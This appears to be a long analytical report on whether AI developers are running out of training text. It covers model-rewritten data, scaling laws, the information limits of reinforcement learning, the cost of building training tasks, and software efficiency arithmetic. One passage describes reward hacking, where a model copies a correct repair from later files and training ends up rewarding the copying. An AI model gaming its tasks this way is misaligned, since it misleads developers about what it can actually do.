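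| Model (parameters) | Human text (billion tokens) | Worth when repeated (billion fresh tokens) | Worth with SynPro (billion fresh tokens) | SynPro's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 | 6.6 | 34.1 | 5.2 times |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 4 | 21.8 | 73.9 | 3.4 times |

Yu and Xiong conclude that the benefit of model-written text persists in larger models, because its improvement in test scores over repeating the same text stays between 7 and 8 per cent. But the advantage measured in text falls from 5.2 to 3.4 times as models get larger.

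The choice of tests may also make the method look better than it is. On average, the 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than one trained on 70 billion distinct human tokens. This was because it did clearly better on CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test (47 per cent against 42), though it did worse on HellaSwag, the test of plausible endings (54 against 56). SynPro turns many documents into questions and answers, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The savings of 1.5 to 1.8 times are probably a better guide to how much the method helps with general text prediction.

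SynPro also tests accumulation in practice. At 400 million parameters, with synthetic text from all rounds, it closed 79 per cent of the gap in scores between models trained on repeated text and models trained on fresh text. With only the newest round, it closed 57 per cent.

### A scaling law for rewritten text

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared repetition and rewriting with a single formula. In the usual scaling law, they replaced the amount of text D with

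D + ηD′

where D′ is the amount of repeated or rewritten text and η is the worth of one such token compared with a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls, so the extra text can never be worth more than a fixed multiple of the original. They call this multiple R* and fitted it as

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

where N is the number of parameters and K, ρ and σ are constants for each method. Both exponents came out negative. Extra passes and rewrites are therefore worth less when the model is larger or has more human text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their constants give these ceilings, in copies of the original text:

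| Model (parameters) | Repetition adds at most | Rewriting adds at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The last row implies that rewriting is useless for large models, but it is extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model did only 0.5 per cent worse with four passes over a quarter of the text than with one pass over all of it, whereas the constants from Qin and colleagues imply about 2 per cent. The two studies used different text, but the formula seems to overstate the harm from repetition at that size, and it may also understate the benefit of rewriting.

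The rewriter was also weak, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the other studies found that rewriting keeps improving with model size beyond that point. The 8-billion-parameter model in *BeyondWeb* gained about as much from synthetic text as the smaller models did, although part of that gain came from selection.

The formula conflicts less with SynPro than the table suggests, because SynPro's models had only 2 tokens of human-written text per parameter. For a 2-billion-parameter model with so little text, the formula allows rewriting to add about five copies of the original. A developer who has run out of text and keeps building larger models also has fewer tokens per parameter, which should make rewriting more valuable. But the larger model size itself should make rewriting less valuable, and nobody has published a test of which effect is larger at the scale of a leading model.

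### How much comes from the teacher

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the rewriter belonged to a family of models that Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the student had. The student may have learned facts and habits of language from the rewriter that were missing from its own training text. If so, the saving would disappear for a leading developer, whose rewriter has learned from the same text as the model being trained.

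Kim and colleagues give several reasons to expect otherwise. They cite an earlier experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at recalling facts by training on its own rewrites. They also found that a student five times larger, and so closer to its teacher in ability, gained more from the same synthetic text. But the larger student had seen only 200 million tokens of human text, so it still had plenty to learn from the teacher.

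They also compared rewriting with *self-distillation*, in which the teacher has the same architecture and training data as the student. An ensemble of self-distilled models approached a loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 of an ensemble without synthetic text. Rewriting lowered that limit by at least 0.12, so it adds something that ensembling doesn't, but the gain could come from the variety of wording or from the teacher's wider knowledge.

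A generator that has learned only from the student's own collection allows a cleaner test. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) trains such a generator to learn how related documents connect, using collections of 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. It then compares the student with a model trained on the same collection repeated 20 times. Kim and colleagues cite this work as a case in which the method improves a model without any outside data. It is therefore the best evidence that synthetic text can help the leading developer, and it uses much more text than the other comparisons with repetition.

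### What developers disclose

Developers seldom say how much of their pretraining text was written by models. *BeyondWeb* says the makers of Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have all reported substantial use of model-rewritten text or meaningful gains from it. This is a vendor's summary of other companies' statements, and it gives no amounts.

The high-quality synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, a web collection from Nvidia, has 1.5 trillion tokens. DatologyAI used its rewriting method, along with other curation, to prepare 7 trillion tokens for a small model from Arcee AI. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 say textbook-style text improved reasoning, but acknowledge weaker factual grounding and a risk of more invented facts.

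The token totals in recent model reports may therefore include a good deal of rewritten text. A developer who reports 15 trillion tokens could have used much less distinct human text, so these totals are a poor measure of how fast developers are using up the stock.

### A larger stock or a better yield

If the savings of 1.48 to 1.80 times held for all the usable text on the web, the effective stock would rise from 300 trillion tokens to between 440 and 540 trillion. Developers could then use 2.2 to 3.2 times as much compute before reaching the limit, by the square-root rule. That would delay the limit by six to nine months, with training compute growing fivefold a year. SynPro's saving of 3.4 times would delay it by about a year and a half. These savings come from collections of at most 4 billion tokens, so the real delay could be shorter or longer.

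The compute needed to write the text would not be the main obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 3 × 10^25 operations, or 6 per cent of Grok 4's training compute, to turn 100 trillion human tokens into 19 times as many synthetic ones. If the model reread the whole source for every rewrite, the total would still be less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Training a large model on the result would take far more compute.

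Rewriting mainly gets more training value from text that people have already written. It can delay a shortage of training text and improve quality by making poor pages clear, but it does much less to widen the range of knowledge the text covers. A model can rewrite a power station's manual in a hundred ways without producing the missing record of how an engineer traced a fault there. It could invent a plausible record, but somebody would have to test the steps on a real or simulated fault to learn whether they work, and that test would add information the manual never contained.

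## Has reinforcement learning removed the need for more text?

When a model tries an invented repair on a simulated fault and learns from the outcome, it is doing a form of *reinforcement learning* (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have relied heavily on RL since OpenAI released o1 in 2024. RL probably explains most of the improvement in OpenAI's models during the years when their pretraining loss barely changed.

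### Learning from a score

A small example is the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Subtracting the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5 removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice, so they have to be added back once. The answer is 999 − 499 − 199 + 99 = 400, but someone who forgets to add them back gets 301.

A developer has a pretrained model write 16 solutions, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Suppose 4 end in 400 and the other 12 in something else, often 301. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer is 400 and 0 if it isn't, so the average is 0.25. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training program subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for a correct solution and −0.25 for a wrong one, and usually rescales the results. It then makes every token of the correct solutions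 more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

A phrase that appears in all 16 solutions gets no net push, because the upward push from the 4 correct solutions (4 × 0.75) cancels the downward push from the 12 incorrect ones (12 × 0.25). Adding back the multiples of 10 happens mostly in the correct solutions, so the model becomes more likely to do it. The only outside information was the problem and its answer, 400, so nobody had to write out a solution for the model to copy.

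A short program could even supply those by replacing 999, 2 and 5 with other numbers and counting the answers one by one. The developer would never run out of problems, but they would all train the same skill. Once the model gets all 16 attempts right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing more. The same happens if all 16 are wrong.

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that supply training tasks. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 to 3 per cent of the time. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 28 per cent in a batch of 16 attempts and 73 per cent in a batch of 64. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. RL therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks as the model improves.

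### Scores against compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the gains from RL with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems the model solves, C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the score the curve approaches but never reaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model makes 91 per cent of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds little. The researchers measured the scores on 1,000 problems of the same kind as the training problems but kept out of training.

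Other developers report a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta did so for its model Muse Spark, using scores on the training tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the S-curve. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, once on 48,000 mathematics problems alone and once with 5,000 coding problems added. Over the first 200 training steps, the line and the S-curve were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued both runs to almost twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code flattened out, as an S-curve does. The early part of a run is therefore a poor guide to where it will level off, and Meta's straight line could be the middle section of an S-curve.

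Developers can spend additional compute on RL or on letting a finished model reason for longer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates, from OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models, that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as 100 times as much reasoning. Ord argues that developers could make such increases only because RL compute started from a very low base. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. If it uses a fifth as much, the same increase multiplies the total by 2.5.

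DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, may already have used close to a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. *RL Environments*, an unsigned web page, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the first RL phase took 6.1 × 10^23 operations. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. These figures don't show how much of R1's ability came from each stage.

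According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth of RL compute for only one or two more years. By September 2026 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at about its earlier rate, so any resulting slowdown had not appeared in the index. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI objects that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Ord's ratio comes from one company's charts, so it is better evidence that returns to RL diminish than of how fast they diminish.

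### How much a score can teach

A second limit concerns information. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a score is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent and 0.14 at 2 per cent. In pretraining, by contrast, every token is a test. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half carries a whole bit.

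On a hard task, the model may write a great deal before it gets its single score. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord takes a million tokens as a reasonable guess for the length of an attempt at the hardest tasks. He estimates that the model then receives less than one bit of information per million tokens, so RL on such tasks yields roughly a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining does. The gap widens as tasks get longer.

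Cheng and colleagues' experiment ran for 200 steps, each with 16 attempts at 512 problems, or 1.6 million attempts in all. The scores contained at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, yet the model became consistently better at mathematics.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), Beren Millidge accepts that RL supplies very few bits but argues that all of them concern success at the task, which is what the developer wants. Most of what a model learns by predicting the next token has no bearing on any particular task. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies far more information than RL, but he says it works less well.

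Millidge also says that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, but each step is large. In Cheng and colleagues' setup, ten steps would involve about 82,000 attempts and up to 1.3 billion tokens written by the model. That requires little human text but a lot of compute.

If Millidge is right, RL can't replace pretraining, because it provides a few targeted bits of information, which can adjust a model already trained on mathematics but can't teach a model English. RL also needs a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, and ordinary web text contains few examples of people doing long tasks on a computer. Developers therefore add a stage called *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks it will face in RL. So RL still requires more text, though of a particular kind and in smaller amounts than pretraining.

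Developers could get more from each attempt by scoring the steps as well as the result. Forethought thinks this could be a big improvement, but that developers can make it only once.

### New skills or better habits?

RL may teach a model new ways to solve problems or only make it use its best existing ways more often. To find out which, researchers measure how many problems a model solves on the first attempt, and how many it solves at least once in, say, 1,024 attempts, before and after RL. If RL just made the model use its existing methods more often, only the first number would rise.

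Cheng and colleagues most often found that training raised the model's success rate at the first attempt but lowered its success rate over many attempts, especially in mathematics. The model became more reliable but abandoned approaches that occasionally worked. On BoxNet, a task at which the untrained model rarely succeeded, both rates rose, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent at the first attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts.

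They also had a language model classify the strategies that Qwen used on 240 questions, with 16 responses to each. After RL, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the responses after RL used a strategy that Qwen had not used in its 16 responses to that question before RL. Some of these strategies may not have been new, because one that Qwen used 5 per cent of the time before RL would be missing from 16 responses in 44 per cent of cases.

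Gains in one field don't reliably carry over to others. The researchers trained Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but not with everything else. They attribute this to RL strengthening the strategies that worked on the practised tasks, which helps in fields that need those strategies and hurts in fields that need different ones. Early results in a training run also predicted later scores less reliably for coding and planning than for mathematics.

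These models had 12 to 14 billion parameters and were trained with RL in one or two fields, so the leading models, which are trained in many, may transfer more of what they learn. But people in the industry also report limited transfer. An environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and Forethought calls generalisation from RL "fairly limited" so far. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that if RL transferred broadly, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. This is weak evidence, since companies keep many results private.

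### Building the tasks

If skills transfer poorly, developers have to build tasks for each skill they want. The model works on each task in an *RL environment*, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a spreadsheet program. Each task also has a goal and a grader, which may be a program or another model that follows a marking scheme.

Barber and Denain collected prices for these:

| Item | Typical price |
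|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Imitation of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful imitation of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they train on, so a faulty task can waste more money in compute than the developer saved by buying it cheaply. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Spent entirely on individual tasks, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them, and training on them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

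The most common worry in the interviews was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In a software project, for example, a model may find the correct repair in a later version of the files and copy it. If it writes the repair itself in 2 attempts out of 100 and copies it in 4, training rewards copying twice as often. Builders need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. Some interviewees also complained of imitation websites with too many bugs to be useful for training.

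Suppliers told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Some contractors, for instance, hand in tasks that a language model wrote. But in some fields experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading developers, told Transformer there is a shortage of people skilled at attacking AI systems. He needs them for tasks that train models to resist such attacks. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he warns that going too fast will "just produce slop".

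Spending on data has still grown quickly. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that developers spend roughly $7 billion a year with all data suppliers, not counting the cost of their own staff. He expects more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. His forecast is based on the view that developers will come to value data as highly as compute, and they are still far from that. OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

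Suppliers' revenues also overstate how much expert work goes into the models. Forethought reports that Mercor, which hires out experts, was taking in about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, but it warns that such figures include the supplier's margin, unskilled work and sales to other customers. But developers also use a good deal of their own compute to produce data. Transformer cites guesses of around 20 per cent of their compute, which for OpenAI's projected budget would be nearly $4 billion.

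### From quantity to coverage

Depue thinks that developers are close to running out of good public text, and that RL relieved the shortage for a while because it could use the math and coding problems already available for free on the internet. He says developers are now running short of hard problems too. He thinks they mostly lack data covering the working knowledge that companies keep private or that nobody has written down. Better algorithms can't make up for this, because a model can't learn efficiently from data that doesn't exist.

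Reed makes the same argument from practice. For most jobs, he says, the web contains writing about the work but no record of the steps, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the code programmers publish is the work itself. That would help explain why models have improved much faster at programming than at most office work, though programs are also easier to check.

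Patel says developers fill the gaps one skill at a time. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings and consultants to write exemplary market research. These experts write examples and marking schemes, and Patel says the model then attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times. But he grants that this can be profitable, because a developer has to teach the model a skill only once and can then sell that skill in billions of sessions.

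Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects models to get past this by building their own tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with the counting problem above. A model can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers pass the check, and practise on them. AI research is also a convenient field to start with, because developers have the real work at hand and can see where a model fails.

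His larger hope is a better learning method. AlphaZero can train one network to play chess and another to play Go, even though the chess network can't play Go. Similarly, AI researchers (human or artificial) might use digital tasks to develop a method that learns as efficiently as a person does, then apply it to any job. Such a method would need very little data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, a model would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

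Reed doubts that models can build good tasks for work they don't yet understand, because they can't tell whether the tasks match the real work. Even in software, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. He adds that some of the missing information doesn't exist anywhere. For example, nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product if the customers don't know themselves. He concludes that models will have to learn such work by doing it, at the speed of the real economy.

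The two sides have different kinds of work in mind. Self-made tasks already help where a computer can reliably check the result, and there seems to be no early limit to them. Negotiation and management have no such check, and Davidson's answer depends on a learning method that nobody has built yet. Until somebody builds it, RL replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of good tasks. Developers can ease that shortage with money, though more slowly in some fields than in others.

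### Above the human-quality ceiling

Experts can't supply better data indefinitely. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Once a system builds better financial models than the bankers do, their examples no longer help. Forethought calls this limit the "human-quality ceiling" in a September 2026 essay.

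Going beyond the ceiling requires creating material better than any available example. Forethought describes two ways to do this. A model can think about a problem for much longer than usual, and the next model can learn to reach the same answer quickly. This takes a lot of compute. The other way is to set tasks that no person can do but that a person or program can check, so that a successful attempt is better than any human example. Experts already build some of these tasks.

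Forethought expects the ceiling to slow, but not stop, an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Suppose that without the ceiling it would take four months to get from human-level AI to a somewhat better system, and one month from there to a far better one. If the lack of human examples makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take six months and a month and a half, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

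This works only if the handicap is about the same at every step. Forethought argues that it is, since no step above the ceiling can draw on human examples. But each step still needs a way to check the results, and checking may get harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. If the handicap grew from a factor of 1.5 at the first step to 6 at the second, both steps would take six months and the acceleration would be gone. Such growth seems unlikely in mathematics, where a program can verify a formal proof however hard it was to find, but more plausible in fields where human judgement is the only test.

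Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. It is less confident about the period before one, when developers still have to teach models to do research. If RL continues to transfer poorly, developers may need to build tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, including deciding which experiments are worth running. Few people have recorded how they make that decision.

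## Do the efficiency gains make up for the shortage?

Reinforcement learning improves models with little new text, but it starts from a pretrained model. It therefore matters whether pretraining can keep its former pace on a fixed amount of text. The calculation below is original arithmetic, not a published result. It combines published rates and constants, and it assumes that:

- training compute grows fivefold a year, and all of it goes to pretraining
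- the developer keeps the same number of tokens per parameter for as long as her text lasts, and then gets no new text at all
- the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested
- the "former pace" is the rate at which the two penalties in that law shrank while text was still growing, software progress included.

### How much faster data efficiency would have to rise

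By the square-root rule, a fivefold rise in compute raises the need for text by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The DeepMind paper behind the law, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), supports a fixed ratio of text to model size, because the two grew in nearly equal proportion under all three of its methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds the ratio nearly constant, since the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal. With published values of the exponents, the need for text grows 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year.

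While text was growing, data efficiency was also rising. Once text stops growing, data efficiency has to supply both kinds of growth, so its yearly growth factor must be 2.2 times what it was before. If it had been rising 1.7-fold a year, for example, it would then have to rise about 3.7-fold.

Villalobos and colleagues cite software progress of about 2.5-fold a year, note that part of it comes from using data more efficiently, and suggest that this might be fast enough to compensate for running out of text. If all of it saved text, 2.5 would be more than 2.2, but the earlier pace of AI progress already included that gain.

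Most methods for learning more from the same text offer a single saving rather than a yearly rate. If compute grows G-fold a year, a k-fold saving covers the growing need for text for ln k / ln √G years:

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth in need for text | 1.5-fold saving | 5-fold saving | 10-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.7 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.6 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
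| 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 0.5 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.4 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |

Simple rewriting of web pages achieved about a 1.5-fold saving, fivefold is the extrapolated limit for ensembles with strong weight decay, and Q Labs claims tenfold. The last column also applies to undertraining if it is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, which would normally require ten times the text. Undertraining then adds just under three years at fivefold growth.

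Ordinary repetition doesn't belong in this table because the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes it. Counting the benefit of four passes again would wrongly add 1.6 years.

Saving text also takes more compute. Kim and colleagues needed ten times the compute to raise their saving from 2.09-fold to 3.75-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer waits 1.4 years for a tenfold increase, and the extra saving covers only 0.7 years of growth in her need for text. If she relied on this method alone, it would reduce the penalty for limited text about half as fast as growing datasets used to.

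### The loss floor in numbers

Two sets of constants are available for the scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the colours of a published chart and fitted the law again. They got different constants:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
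| Corrected (2024) | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected fit is better. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged errors that it should have summed, as its researchers later confirmed. The original constants also imply that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio it actually used.

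With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens and a model of unlimited size, the corrected fit gives a floor of

1.8172 + 2085.43 / (3 × 10^14)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0106 = 1.8278

and the original fit gives 1.6934 + 0.0308 = 1.7242. The next table starts from a model with 15 trillion parameters, or 20 tokens per parameter, and adds compute. In the "text fixed" columns, all of the added compute goes into a larger model.

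| Training compute | Corrected fit, text fixed | Corrected fit, text grows | Original fit, text fixed | Original fit, text grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10^28 | 1.8404 | 1.8404 | 1.7380 | 1.7380 |
| 10 times | 1.8334 | 1.8326 | 1.7305 | 1.7249 |
| 100 times | 1.8303 | 1.8274 | 1.7271 | 1.7157 |
| without limit | 1.8278 | 1.8172 | 1.7242 | 1.6934 |

Cheaper compute lets the developer reach the lower losses in her column sooner, but never a loss below the one in the last row. A fivefold gain in data efficiency does lower that floor, to 1.8231 on the corrected fit and 1.7129 on the original.

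Under the corrected fit, reaching the floor with enough text would take 83 times the compute, starting from 20 tokens per parameter. It would take 56 times the compute starting from about 14 tokens per parameter, the fit's best ratio at this scale. Undertraining is then worth 2.5 to 2.7 years of compute growth, slightly less than the hundredfold estimate implies.

These losses are given to four decimal places but are far less certain than that. The standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03, about three times the text penalty at 300 trillion tokens. Both fits are based on training runs of at most 500 billion tokens, a six-hundredth of 300 trillion. The original fit also gives a text penalty three times as high as the corrected fit does.

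The form of the law may be wrong too. *Skaling* (2026) compares the law with a formula in which model size and the amount of text interact, as Xu and colleagues also proposed. On one full set of training runs, the new formula's error was about a third as large when predicting results for larger models, and less than half as large when predicting results for more text. The two formulas' errors were nearly equal on the most distant predictions in that set.

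Developers may also approach the floor faster than the table shows. With well-tuned weight decay, Kim and colleagues found that the size penalty fell almost in proportion to 1/N, whereas in the usual law it falls roughly as the cube root of 1/N. If this held at large scale, a developer would get most of the gain from undertraining within a year or two and then have little left to gain.

### Three kinds of software progress

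Suppose that better software cuts the compute needed to a third each year, the most widely quoted rate, while compute itself grows fivefold. Together, these gave the same pace of progress as a 15-fold yearly rise in compute with unchanged software. To sustain that pace on a fixed amount of text, developers would have to raise data efficiency by √15, or 3.9-fold, a year. How close they get depends on what the threefold software gain consists of.

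The table uses the corrected constants and starts when the amount of training text stops growing. It expresses progress in years at the former pace, so a developer whose progress had not slowed would score 5.0 after five years.

| What software progress does | Yearly rise in data efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long-run pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves compute only | none | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0% |
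| Saves text as much as compute | 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 83% |
| Halfway between these | 1.7-fold | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 42% |
| Depends on growing scale | 1.6-fold | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 36% |

The first row shows the pessimist's case. Mixture-of-experts models fit this case, while the Chinchilla rebalancing was worse because it increased the need for text. Even in this case, progress continues at first, and a developer would notice little difference in the first year.

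In the second row, the problem nearly disappears. The NanoGPT speedrun gives that row some support, since contestants cut compute mostly by training on fewer tokens, but their rate was about 1.6-fold a year rather than threefold. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that he and his co-authors attributed more of past software progress to using data more efficiently than to using parameters more efficiently. He calls this weak evidence, because the error ranges were very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

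If software progress reduced the need for text as much as the need for compute, a rate of about fivefold a year would fully offset the shortage. Ho's best guess for software progress is tenfold, well above that rate. But developers with such methods would have needed less text each year, whereas the datasets of notable models grew about 2.4-fold a year. Growing overtraining may explain some of this growth, but probably not all.

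The switch from LSTMs to Transformers fits the third row, with estimated savings of 26-fold in compute and fivefold in text. Dataset growth fits it too. If software progress is evenly split, the model predicts that datasets grow 2.2-fold a year, which is close to the actual rate.

The last row shows the result if software progress slows when scale stops growing, from threefold a year to 1.6-fold, the approximate rate at a fixed scale. The calculation generously treats all of that remaining progress as reducing the text needed. The main evidence for such a slowdown comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who trace most of the past gain to two changes whose benefits depend on scale. They warn that limits on compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. A limit on text would probably have some of the same effect, because their larger models also trained on more text.

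The last two rows seem the most likely. In them, pretraining makes three to three and a half years' worth of progress, at its former pace, over five years without new text. On these assumptions, efficiency gains make up for a good part of the shortage in the first few years and less than half of it in the long run. Nobody has measured the split well, and with a different split the gains could make up for almost any share of the shortage, from none to nearly all.

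### Does software progress need more data?

Forethought argues that a shortage in the quantity of data won't hold back an intelligence explosion. Forecasts of such an explosion extrapolate software progress, which by definition means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. This process therefore doesn't need a growing amount of data. Some people object that past discoveries took more and more experiments, but Forethought replies that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

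The reply about experiments is right, but the definition assumes too much. Published rates measure savings in compute, which don't necessarily reduce the amount of text needed. Compute barely grows in Forethought's scenario, which helps its case because the need for text then stays constant if software progress is split evenly between saving compute and saving text. But if a threefold yearly gain saves only compute, the need for text grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year, even with no new chips.

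Curation weakens the argument further. Forethought accepts that better data may account for a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. To the extent that this progress came from filtering the web, forecasts that extrapolate it assume continued use of a finite stock. The benefit of filtering may also shrink with scale. "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", a paper cited in Forethought's newsletter, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which the compute efficiency of most older web datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, although the makers of the newest dataset claimed a tenfold gain for it.

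Forethought takes seriously the idea that efficiency gains depend on scale, but it considers a shortage of compute rather than data. It says that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant, and that this could block an intelligence explosion. This is because progress accelerates only if r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, is above 1. Halving r from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore stop the acceleration.

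"A shortage of compute" is the right description when compute is constant. It doesn't fit a developer whose compute grows while her supply of text stays the same, because she can build the bigger models that scale-dependent gains require but has no more text to train them on.

Forethought's argument gives good reason to expect that software progress can continue without more text. But Forethought neither shows nor claims that pretraining would keep its former pace. It says that limits on data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from scaling pretraining. It also thinks that progress in 2025 would have been faster with more good internet text, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

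### Faster research

All these rows assume that research continues at its past pace. Villalobos and colleagues expect it to speed up where text is scarce. Developers have spent far more on compute than on data, and as text becomes more limiting than compute, they have a reason to move money and people towards data efficiency.

Automated research could add much more. Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could test data filters on small models, and they could search for data-efficient training methods in the same way. One of Kim and colleagues' runs with 1.4 billion parameters took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, so the compute that trained Grok 4 would be enough for nearly 40 million such runs.

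The speed-up needed to fully offset the shortage depends on the kind of software progress. Data efficiency would have to improve about 1.2 times as fast as before if software saves text as much as compute, 2.5 times as fast in the halfway case, and 2.9 times as fast if progress had dropped to its fixed-scale rate. If software saves only compute, no speed-up is enough, and researchers would have to find a different kind of improvement. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic recently accelerated 1.9-fold, but that figure includes every source of progress, not just data efficiency.

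Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that an improvement may look modest or even harmful until somebody tries it at large scale. An automated researcher limited to small runs would adopt some changes that don't help at large scale and miss improvements whose value shows only there.

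Ho thinks large gains at constant compute are probably hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them, but he can't rule out that many very capable AI systems would succeed. He also thinks a shortage of training compute may matter less for improvements in data quality, such as better reinforcement learning environments.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation ignores that developers overtrain their models, meaning they use more text per parameter than is compute-optimal. Overtraining makes them run out of text sooner, but they can then keep scaling for a while by making their models larger. A developer who overtrains fivefold can put the next fivefold increase in compute, which takes a year, into a larger model before the ratio of text to parameters falls to the compute-optimal level. One who overtrains a hundredfold can do this for almost three years.

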